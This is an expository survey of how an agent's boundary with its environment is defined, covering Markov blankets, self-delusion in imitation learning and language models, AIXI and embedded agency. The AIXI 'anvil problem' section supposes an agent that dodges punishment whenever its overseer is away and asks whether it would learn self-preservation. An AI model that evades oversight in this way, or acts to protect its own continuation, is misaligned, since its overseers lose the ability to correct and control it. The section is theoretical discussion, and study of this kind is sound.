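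p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) · p(μ | b)

Given the blanket's state b, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside, and vice versa. The blanket consists of sensory states, which carry influence from the outside in, and active states, which carry it from the inside out. A brain's blanket consists of its sensory receptors and muscles, and a bacterium's includes its cell membrane. If this approach works, it yields the agent–environment boundary and the observations and actions that cross it.

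Exchanging η and μ leaves the equation unchanged, so it doesn't determine which side is the agent. One side's active states are the other side's sensory states, just as Abel and colleagues found when they swapped actions and observations. Having a blanket doesn't make something an agent either, since John's phone call has one, made up of the alarm and his tinnitus. Someone still has to choose the variables and decide which of them are internal.

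### The dispute over what a blanket is

Some of Friston's collaborators and followers treat Markov blankets as physical things. *Multiscale integration* identifies a cell's blanket with its outer membrane. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes organisms as blankets nested within blankets, from single cells to a whole human being.

Bruineberg and colleagues object that a blanket in Pearl's sense belongs to a model, and that the modeller decides what goes into it. The alarm network leaves out the neighbours' phone batteries, for example. If someone adds John's battery, it joins the blanket of his phone call, although nothing in the neighbourhood has changed. They propose the name "Pearl blankets" for the statistical tool and "Friston blankets" for supposed physical boundaries. Scientists can use a Pearl blanket to simplify calculations about an organism.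 But to claim that the organism itself has such a boundary and draws inferences across it, they need philosophical premises in addition to the mathematics.

The journal published this argument with replies from other researchers. Ramstead's *The empire strikes back* (2021) disputed the distinction between the two kinds of blanket, and Kiefer and Hohwy's *Bayesian realism and structural representation* also challenged Bruineberg and colleagues' view of blankets. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, found the distinction helpful but saw a continuum instead of two camps. One can treat a blanket as a mere tool, as literally the edge of a cell, or, in between, as a useful approximation of a real edge. The middle position seems reasonable, but someone still has to check against the cell whether the approximation is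 good in any given case.

Other replies were harsher. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if one accepts Friston blankets, they don't establish what supporters of the free energy principle use them to establish. *There is no "inference within a model"* argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head, which is the dispute over Otto's notebook. The alarm example suggests why. A modeller can draw a blanket around Otto alone or around Otto and his notebook, and both may satisfy the equation.

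*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) points out that to learn from its own interventions, a creature has to represent its own boundary as well as the causal structure of the world. Otherwise it can't tell which changes its actions caused. The commentary concludes that where the blanket lies depends on the observer. A biologist can correctly identify an animal's blanket without the animal being able to represent that boundary itself.

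### Do living things have blankets?

A separate argument is about whether organisms satisfy the equation at all. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers critics who say that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket and so fall outside the free energy principle. It cites a mathematical proof that, as the number of dimensions grows, essentially all systems have one. The proof relies on a weaker notion, "soft blankets", which can leak. This helps defend the principle's generality, but it makes blankets less useful for finding agents. If nearly every large system has a blanket, having one doesn't distinguish a bacterium from a cloud. Someone also has to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

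Friston's theory assumes that, under some conditions, a system whose inside and outside have no direct connection has a blanket, meaning that the two are independent given the present state of the boundary between them. A doorbell shows how this can fail. Suppose a visitor can affect the person inside a house only by ringing the bell. Once the bell has stopped, it is silent whether or not anyone rang it. Yet a resident who believes someone is at the door is more likely to have a visitor than one who doesn't. Inside and outside are still correlated given the bell's present state, so the bell is not a blanket even though it is their only connection.

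The assumption that missing connections are enough to produce a Markov blanket comes from networks without loops, according to *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022). In those networks, a simple rule finds the blanket from the connections alone. But organisms and their surroundings influence each other in loops, and organisms are out of equilibrium because they need a constant supply of energy. The paper uses two standard models of such systems to question the assumption.

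*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) acknowledges the complaints that many systems seem to have several blankets and that the definition doesn't fit things that exchange matter with their surroundings. A candle flame, for instance, keeps its shape while new gas constantly passes through it. The paper attributes many of these problems to the assumption that blankets are static. It instead allows boundaries to move, appear and disappear, and it models whole paths through time rather than momentary states. This should help with the doorbell, since the bell's history includes the ring even when its present state doesn't.

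However, the method is designed to find macroscopic objects, and an object need not be an agent. A flame has a moving edge, but it doesn't choose where to go. Jørgensen and colleagues' 2026 test for agency checks whether a policy would differ if the rest of the system worked differently. It takes the variables as given, so it doesn't find the agent's edge.

### What survives at a distance

John Wentworth, who raised the puzzle about crabs, has suggested that the line between agent and environment exists only in a zoomed-out description. Up close, there is no sharp boundary between a person and the air around her, only molecules affecting other molecules. But noise wipes out most of the detail about one part of the world before it reaches distant parts. Astronomers can use a star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass to predict its effect on a distant star, without knowing how its plasma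 moves. Given such summaries, the details of the two stars are approximately independent.

Wentworth applies this to a laptop running a short program that sets x to 12 and prints 5x + 3. The user sees 63 on the screen but not the voltage of any particular transistor, and the laptop can't detect the position of any particular molecule in her body. He derives an agent–environment boundary from this by dividing the world into the system, the things far away from it and the noisy variables in between, then averaging over the noisy variables. The system's action is the information about it that still matters far away, and its observation is the information about the distant world that still matters to it.

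Like a Markov blanket, this approach relies on things being independent once certain information is known. But the summaries don't have to correspond to a physical layer such as a membrane, so the exact place where the system ends matters less. Wentworth notes that one could draw the line at a person's eye, photoreceptors or optic nerve, and all three would carry much the same information about distant objects. The output side is more definite because it consists of whatever the agent takes itself to control when it plans, but this can also vary. For example, a driver may treat her car as part of herself while driving.

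One consequence is that an observation, in Wentworth's version, is a fact about the environment that reaches the agent through a noisy channel, so the agent may get it wrong. The woman with the umbrella wants to know whether it is raining, but the drops running down her window may come from a neighbour's sprinkler. In Sutton and Barto's loop, the observation is simply the signal that arrives, so the agent can't be wrong about it.

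Wentworth's proposal takes a detailed model of the world and returns actions and observations, but someone still has to pick out the system and decide what counts as far away. Wentworth recognises that this depends on more than distance, since a sensitive instrument across the room may detect what a person at the keyboard can't. If an eavesdropper can recover the laptop's voltages, those voltages are part of its output for the eavesdropper, although the user still sees only 63. Programmers call this a leaking abstraction, and computer engineers try to prevent it. Animals evolved without any specification that rules out such leaks, so there may be no clean set of summaries to find for them.

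The procedure also works equally well for stars, laptops and people, so it can't identify agents by itself. But it might supply a reason to use some variables and not others, which Kenton and colleagues' test lacks. A modeller could first find the summaries that survive at a distance, and then check whether the process that produces one of them adapts when its effects change. She would still have to choose a distance, and she would need to experiment on the system as well as observe it.

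## Actions as choices and actions as evidence

Drivers who have heard a forecast of ice slow down, even where they can't see any. Suppose engineers train a self-driving car to imitate recordings of these drivers, but the recordings leave out the forecast. In the recordings, high speed is good evidence that the road is free of ice. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* that the car may treat its own speed as the same evidence, and infer from driving fast that there can be no ice.

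The car has treated its own action as if a well-informed driver had chosen it. This mistake can't happen in Sutton and Barto's loop, because the designer labels the actions. But many learning programs, including the language models behind chatbots, are now sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence from everything before it. When a sequence model generates an action, the action joins the sequence like any other item, and it may not be marked as the model's own.

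### Seeing an action and setting it

P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome o given that someone has seen action a happen. Finding it is called conditioning on a. P(o | do(a)), in Judea Pearl's notation, is the probability of o if someone sets a from outside, whatever usually determines it. This is called intervening. The two can differ when a hidden cause θ influences both the action and the outcome:

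P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ)

Only the last factor differs, because seeing the action changes the probability of each hidden cause and setting it does not. In the driving example, θ is whether there is ice, a is the speed and o is whether the car skids. Few of the fast cars in the recordings skid, because drivers who knew about the ice had slowed down. A car that is made to drive fast whether or not there is ice will skid more often.

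### Two boxes and one prize

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the mistake with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. A demonstrator who knows where it is opens one of them. In their version she always finds the prize, but they note that the argument also holds if she sometimes errs, so here she finds it 90% of the time. A learner studies many records of which box she opened and what was inside.

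| | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She opens box 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| She opens box 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The learner now has to imitate her without knowing where the prize is. She opens each box half the time, so it samples a box with equal probability and gets box 1. If it treats this pick as one of hers, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | a = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

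Before lifting the lid, the agent expects the prize with probability 0.9. If it had sampled box 2, it would have been equally confident about that box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The mistake is in the 0.9 and 0.1 on the right-hand side, which describe how the demonstrator picks. The learner picks box 1 with probability 0.5 wherever the prize is. Treating the pick as an intervention means using that fact:

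P(prize in 1 | do(a = 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The pick cancels out and leaves the learner where it started, which is correct.

The demonstrator's choice, by contrast, is evidence of where the prize is. A learner that sees her choose box 1 should expect the prize there with probability 0.9, but it would lose this information if it treated every action as an intervention. The learner therefore has to know whose action it was. It can learn about the world from its own actions only through their effects, for example by looking inside the box.

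The learner also needs to know what causes what, which it can't learn from the records alone. Suppose the demonstrator knows nothing, but a stagehand waits until she has chosen a box and then slips the prize into it 90% of the time. The table of frequencies would be the same. But now anyone who picks box 1 has a 0.9 chance of the prize, so P(o | do(a)) is also 0.9. Ortega and colleagues make the same point by reversing the arrow between the action and the hidden cause.

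### How losing can raise confidence

Opening the box corrects the learner at once. When feedback is less reliable, the delusion can last. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms, of which the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A demonstrator who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know the best arm, θ, can update its beliefs in two ways:

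- counting its own pulls as evidence: P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) · Π P(aₜ | θ) · P(oₜ | θ, aₜ)
- treating them as interventions: P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) · Π P(oₜ | θ, aₜ)

Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, but the demonstrator would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. An imitator that counts both its own pull and the loss as evidence doubles the odds of arm 3 against each of the others, so its probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 1/5 to 1/3. An imitator that counts only the loss lowers that probability to 1/13. If the first imitator keeps pulling arm 3 and losing, it becomes more confident each time that arm 3 is the best.

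Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of twenty pulls for each method. The imitator that counted its pulls as evidence soon favoured one arm in each run, but that arm was the best one in only one run. The other imitator was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each run.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested a similar problem more thoroughly, with 100 trials of 2,000 pulls at each setting. They varied how often the demonstrator erred and how often the feedback was wrong. The imitator that treated its own pulls as the demonstrator's matched her performance at some settings and failed at others, and a slight change in the settings could make the difference. This may be because reliable feedback can outweigh the false evidence from the imitator's own pulls. If the feedback in Ortega and colleagues' example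 were right 90% of the time, a loss would divide the odds of arm 3 by nine, which more than offsets the factor of six from the pull. The imitator was also less likely to fail when the demonstrator was less reliable, since her choices were weaker evidence.

When the imitator failed, it could keep choosing its first arm indefinitely, succeeding only in the one trial out of five when that arm was right. Self-driving car researchers had already seen imitators repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration command, a behavior Swamy and colleagues call latching. The imitator needs its history to work out what the demonstrator knew, but the history also contains the actions that mislead it. On several simulated control tasks, imitators trained only on recordings did worse when they could see the history.

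### Training the learner on its own actions

One remedy is for the demonstrator to comment while the learner acts. Ortega (2024), in *How to translate third-person into first-person?*, compares this to a driving lesson. The student steers and feels how the car responds, and the instructor then tells him what she would have done.

Ortega and colleagues' procedure, which they call counterfactual teaching, works as follows:

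1. The learner predicts what the demonstrator would do, and samples its own action from that prediction.
2. The environment responds to the learner's action.
3. The demonstrator, who knows θ, reveals what she would have done.
4. Training raises the probability that the learner gives to her answer, without penalising it for the action it took.

Suppose the learner can choose between the two boxes twice before either is opened. In recordings of the demonstrator, her second choice matches her first 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), because both depend on where the prize is. But if the learner makes the first choice and the demonstrator makes the second, the two match only 50% of the time. After training on such cases, the learner stops treating its own choice as a clue to where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues prove that, with enough training and a flexible enough model, the learner makes the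 predictions it would make if it treated past actions as interventions.

An older algorithm, DAgger, also asks a demonstrator for corrections in situations the learner has got itself into. It prepares the learner for situations the demonstrator never visits, so a learner that could already predict the demonstrator perfectly would gain little from it. That learner would still be prone to self-delusion, because its model is accurate for the recordings and goes wrong only when the learner starts choosing the actions. A larger model or more recordings therefore won't remove self-delusion.

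Vuorio and colleagues propose that the learner explore by itself when no demonstrator is available to answer questions. The car would first drive in different conditions to learn how ice affects its handling. It could then infer which of the recorded drivers were on ice and learn what they did there. On the road, it would judge whether there is ice from how it handles, without counting its own choice of speed as evidence. Swamy and colleagues show that other methods that interact with the environment also avoid latching, as long as the feedback eventually reveals the hidden cause and early mistakes can be undone.

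Learning from recordings alone is much harder. If the demonstrator opened box 1 in a recording and the learner picks box 2, the recording doesn't contain her advice for that situation. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize may be somewhere else in that recording. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can be enough in principle, but their proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length, in which the hidden cause never changes and every action occurs in every state infinitely often.

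### When watching is as good as acting

Sometimes the problem doesn't arise. If the boxes are made of glass, the learner can see everything that guided the demonstrator. More generally, if the visible context c fixes the hidden cause, then

P(o | a, c) = P(o | do(a), c)

and a learner can safely copy what it sees. Ortega notes that researchers on imitation usually assume this without stating it. It holds, for example, when the demonstrator acts optimally in a Markov decision process whose state the learner can see in full.

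According to Vuorio and colleagues, the delusion can also be too small to matter when most of the evidence about the hidden cause comes from the environment's responses rather than the demonstrator's choices. If a car skids when it first brakes, the learner driving it soon has strong evidence of ice, whatever it inferred from the car's speed. The delusion is likely to be large when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same circumstances and the environment responds unpredictably.

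Whether recordings are useful also depends on what the hidden cause affects. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that they are useless for imitation if the hidden cause doesn't affect how the state changes and the learner has no other information about the cause or the reward. Imitation becomes possible if the reward doesn't depend on the hidden cause. For single decisions, researchers have found a complete test of when imitation is possible, given a diagram of which variables influence which. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) addresses the harder case of several decisions in a row.

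### Mistaking one's own later moves

A sequence model can also be wrong about what it will do next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

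Suppose a model learns from players who choose their moves at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. This means a third of the winners started with a diamond, so a model asked to play like a winner will start with a diamond only a third of the time. Yet it would win every game it started that way, because it would also copy the winners' next two moves. The model chooses its first move as if a worse player were going to make the others, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence.

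Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. After the first round, the model always follows a diamond with two more. Each further round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that if the model initially gives every action some chance, repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in any game of finite length with finitely many states and actions.

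Douglas and colleagues also tested whether retraining removes self-delusion. They trained a small sequence model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five changed from game to game and only the experts knew their settings. The experts never needed a second attempt, so the model learned to predict that the lock would open once someone had set the last switches. The researchers then had the model play, labelled its failures as failures and trained it on the results. Their measure of the gap between the model's predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the retraining mainly corrected its predictions.

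The labels are essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model is retrained on text that includes its own unchecked output, the training will only confirm its delusions.

### Evidence from language models

Douglas and colleagues left full-size language models for later work. In their example, a model doesn't know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model may treat it as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeat the claim. Several experiments have found similar behaviour, though none isolates the cause as cleanly as the two boxes do.

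In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models a text version of the slot machine with ten buttons, and a history in which one button appeared repeatedly. The 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its payouts were low, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the smaller model's own attempts cut its rate from 70% to 35% when the button had been repeated at most ten times, but the rate stayed high after many repetitions. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training on recorded text. Since the larger model mostly lacked it, some of it may be simple copying, which doesn't require self-delusion.

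In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as the words came up one by one. The researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. They scored each new step by whether the model had added the right amount to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. More errors in the history still led to more new errors. Model size did not help, as this happened even in models with over 200 billion parameters that were almost perfect after an error-free history.

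The models had the whole list here, so no fact about the task was hidden from them. But the errors could still be evidence about the author, because text that already contains many mistakes is likely to contain more. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But these models also lose their earlier reasoning after each turn, so they may work out each step afresh. Deleting the history helped the other models too, which fits the second explanation. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught the models to discount their own actions.

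*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented models with the same errors either as their own output or as someone else's. Many models corrected an error in someone else's text but not in their own. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models without reasoning training, and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led models to make some of the missing corrections. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a model's work in a new session, where the model receives it as outside text, but doesn't directly test whether this removes the blind spot.

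### Could a model work out who acted?

These models respond differently to text that appears under their own name, which suggests an objection to Ortega and colleagues. A model may not need anyone to tell it which actions are interventions if it can infer from the context who produced them. Chat software already marks which turns belong to the user and which to the model.

Ortega and colleagues' theory allows for this, but it gives the model much more to learn. They recommend treating a symbol x and its self-produced version do(x) as two different symbols, each with its own consequences. A history of three binary symbols can take 8 forms, or 64 if the model might have produced any of them itself. In a conversation, nobody knows in advance who will say what, so the model would have to learn both versions of every symbol.

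A label is also useful only if the model has learned the right thing about it. Suppose half the records of the two boxes come from the demonstrator and half from people who guess. A model that can't distinguish them will predict a prize with 70% probability. If each record includes the picker's name, the model can learn to predict 90% for her and 50% for the guessers. But if its own picks then appear under her name, it will predict 90% for those too. Similarly, if experts who knew the answers wrote all the example replies for a chatbot, the chatbot would learn that whatever appears in its own turns is probably true.

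With suitable records, a model could even do without labels. Suppose one person plays several rounds, and someone hides the prize again before each one. After one frog, the probability that the player is the demonstrator drops from 1/2 to 1/6. After five frogs and five prizes, it is below 1%. A model that had learned this pattern could infer from its own results that it was guessing. It would still be overconfident in the first round, before it had any results. To learn the pattern, it would need records that include people who guess. Reinforcement learning can supply such records, since the model takes the actions itself and the environment shows the results.

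## Agents inside the world they model

A learner that never predicts its own actions can't mistake them for evidence about the world. AIXI, an idealised learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, avoids self-delusion in this way. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and treats its own actions as inputs to each one.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI's rule for choosing its action at step k in one line:

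aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- Each q is a program that simulates a possible environment. A universal computer U runs q on a list of actions and prints the resulting observations o and rewards r. Only programs that reproduce everything the agent has received so far count.
- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves its weight.
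- The square brackets add up the rewards from now until the agent's lifetime ends at step m.
- The alternating maximums and sums describe planning. At each future step the agent picks the best action, then averages over what the environment might send back.

Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 0.8. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a button and the longer one predicts 0, pressing the button has an expected reward of 0.8. If AIXI presses the button and gets no reward, it discards the shorter program.

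No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Hutter calls it more a theory or definition than an algorithm. A simplified version learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a small form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

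The agent–environment boundary appears in the formula in two places. First, the programs take the actions as input rather than predicting them, so AIXI's own choices don't lead it to revise its view of the world. Second, the formula sets every future action by taking a maximum, so AIXI plans as if it will go on choosing by the same rule until step m. No program can simulate a world in which something makes AIXI choose differently, although a program can simulate one in which its actions achieve nothing.

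### The anvil problem

Researchers call an agent modeled as separate from its environment Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body. The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Cartesian agent* contrasts such an agent with a human, whose atoms are the same kind as those around her. An anvil landing on her head would not only cause pain but also destroy the brain she needs to feel anything afterwards.

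Suppose engineers ran an approximation of AIXI on a computer inside a robot. The agent could study that computer like any other object, but it would have no hypothesis in which the computer produced the agent's choices. It might therefore drop an anvil on the computer to see what happened.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, discusses possible fixes in a dialogue between a defender of AIXI and a critic. The defender first suggests a scanner that reports the state of the computer's transistors. The critic replies that AIXI would learn to predict the readings but would still plan as if its memories will be intact when it makes later choices. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it.

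The defender then proposes punishing AIXI more and more as it approaches a cliff. But AIXI may work out that the punishment comes from a person pressing a button, and that it can go near the edge without being punished when she is away. It may also suspect that a large reward is waiting at the bottom. Such training also covers only the dangers the trainers recognise.

Another idea is to include programs that stop, which would represent the agent's death. The critic objects that a program with a special rule for stopping is longer than one that carries on, so an agent whose experience has never stopped would favour the program that carries on. The defender answers that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor might well predict 2 and then endless zeros, even if it had never seen a zero. The critic accepts this but doubts that a robot approaching a cliff would experience anything like a countdown.

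Several readers thought Bensinger had overstated the problem. One pointed out that AIXI's programs include models of worlds in which one action makes all later actions useless. AIXI could avoid that action without any idea of death, because it would expect little reward afterwards. Another reader imagined AIXI running on linked machines in several places. When one machine broke, AIXI would find that it could no longer see or act there, and it might infer what would happen if it lost them all.

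Readers also disagreed about which hypotheses are simpler. One argued that a program that predicts experience will continue normally after the computer is destroyed has to exempt one lump of matter from the laws of physics, which makes the program longer. Another replied that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight has to single out that lump anyway, because AIXI's actions and observations pass through it.

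AIXI can therefore represent the loss of its influence, but not a change in how it chooses. The dispute is whether it would learn to avoid that loss before causing it. Bensinger accepts that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually developed a concept of death. One reader, a parent, added that children make the same kind of mistake and survive because adults watch them. Hutter lists as an open question whether AIXI could learn self-preservation or would need some of it from the start.

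### Playing a game and living in a world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function that takes button presses and returns pictures, so he can compare two plans by working out what the function returns for each. Emmy has no such function, because she lives inside the world she wants to change and her choice is one of the events in it.

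Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she can't hold even one complete hypothesis about it. She therefore can't learn as AIXI does, by starting with every possible hypothesis and crossing out the wrong ones. She can alter herself, so she needs some way to tell whether the altered Emmy would still pursue her goals. Her parts may also work against each other. If she sets up a process to earn money for some further purpose, that process may pursue money in ways that undermine the purpose.

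Even Emmy's inputs and outputs may be unclear. Suppose she is a robot, and a second robot runs the same program and has had the same experiences. Whatever she decides, the other robot decides too. Demski and Garrabrant note that she might count herself as controlling one robot or both, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself.

They illustrate the loss of the function with a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. Emmy wants as much money as possible. But if she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10, she assigns probability zero to taking the $5. To calculate what would happen if she took the $5, she would have to divide by zero in P(o | a) = P(o, a) / P(a).

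An agent that relies on logical proof can do worse. Suppose it takes the $10 unless it proves the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. If the agent found a proof, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half would be true.
2. It would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half would be true as well.
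3. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the agent can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that any statement for which this can be shown has a proof.

Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

An agent that is uncertain about its own behaviour may still misjudge actions it rarely takes. If it almost always turns left, it may believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, since a damaged agent would probably do other foolish things too, and so it keeps turning left. Demski and Garrabrant consider having the agent deliberately try each action now and then, so that it could learn what turning right leads to when its circuits are working.

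### A policy that can break

A fixed policy can describe an agent that learns, because the policy takes the agent's whole history as input. But heat can damage a robot's processor without leaving any trace in that history, and the robot then stops following the policy. Engineers who think of the robot mainly as a policy may pay too little attention to the sensors, motors and processor that carry it out.

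A robot that models itself as a fixed policy can make similar mistakes. If an overloaded processor makes its wheels turn late, the robot has to attribute the delay to something in the environment, such as a slippery floor. If an engineer corrects its program, it can't make sense of her actions, because its model doesn't allow its program to change. It may also misjudge people. If it works out what a child wants and assumes that her wants are as fixed as its own program, it will keep serving those same wants after she has grown up.

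These mistakes hardly matter for a robot vacuum cleaner. For machines that can rewrite themselves, a designer could let some actions change the policy, but she would need to replace the many planning methods and theorems that assume the policy stays the same while the agent looks ahead.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, drop the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. They first let the two share storage, so the environment can modify the agent. They then have the environment do all the agent's computing, so the agent no longer has an outside processor that keeps running whatever happens in the environment. Their measure of intelligence applies to agents that the environment can slow down or rewrite.

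*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses a theory that, in its most extreme form, treats the agent as just a collection of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that this approach seems to capture all the problems of being inside the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful as a theory of intelligence.

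### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth and Hutter study a smaller change to AIXI. They call an observation together with its reward a percept. AIXI's hypotheses take actions as input and predict percepts, while those of their Joint AIXI predict the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts. If h is the history so far, Joint AIXI's prediction of the next percept e after an action a is

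ξ(e | h, a) = Σᵢ w(νᵢ | h, a) · νᵢ(e | h, a)

The weight w of each hypothesis νᵢ now depends partly on how well νᵢ predicted the agent's own actions. An action can therefore shift the weights before the environment responds, much as picking a box raised the learner's confidence that the prize was inside. Joint AIXI conditions on its actions, whereas AIXI treats them as interventions.

Many people had assumed that Joint AIXI would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove it. In their environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, Joint AIXI never settles on the right prediction. The probability it gives to the correct reward is infinitely often below 1 by at least some fixed amount.

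AIXI can't fail in this way. If the copying program has a weight of 1/1,024 among AIXI's hypotheses, the probability AIXI gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards never falls below 1/1,024, however long the sequence, so its individual predictions must approach certainty. A distribution P dominates another distribution Q if there is a constant c > 0 such that P(x) ≥ c · Q(x) for every sequence x. AIXI's mixture dominates every environment it contains. Joint AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate AIXI's, because the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards can fall towards zero.

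Joint AIXI fails in the copying environment because it keeps assigning probability to the sequence ending, even though it has learned that the wrong reward is unlikely. Some of its hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Suppose it gives 0.69 to the correct reward, 0.01 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.30 to no further output. Normalisation divides the first two figures by their total of 0.70, which raises the probability of the correct reward to about 0.99. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with normalisation, Joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions it takes.

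However, normalisation removes the missing probability, which was the closest thing Joint AIXI had to a prediction of its own death. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably won't extend to environments with random outcomes.

Changing the order of the calculation also helps. Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that first turns each joint hypothesis into an environment and then averages the environments. The hypotheses then gain or lose weight only according to how well they predict percepts, and this mixture does dominate AIXI's.

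### Why the agent is missing from its own hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter's negative result concerns the worst possible sequence of actions, which no computer program could produce. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. They assume the worst possible sequence because Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can describe.

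The probabilities in those hypotheses are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate them from below with increasingly accurate estimates, but need not give a bound on the error. To choose an action, the agent must compare such values. Suppose the current estimates are 0.4 for one action and 0.3 for another. The second could still rise to 0.6, so the agent can't yet tell which action is better, and it may never be able to. An agent that always picks the better action is therefore not lower semicomputable, so none of Joint AIXI's hypotheses correctly describes its own choices. AIXI has the same problem when its environment contains another AIXI.

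In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain why researchers can't fix an incomplete list of possible agents just by adding the missing one. Suppose two players each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and the first player's best policy is missing from the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's predictions, so her best policy may change to one that is missing from the first player's list. The lists have to contain, from the outset, the policies that players using them would choose.

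Reflective oracles, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed in 2015, make such lists possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probability that a program will produce a given output, even if that program can consult the same oracle. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The oracle can answer "yes" at random half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and at that threshold the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

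Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle with guesses that eventually settle. But the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

### An agent that predicts itself

Meulemans and colleagues combine these ideas. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts. Averaging them gives a mixture ρ with two parts:

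- a self-model, ρ(a | h), which predicts the agent's next action;
- an environment model, ρ(e | h, a), which predicts the percept that follows.

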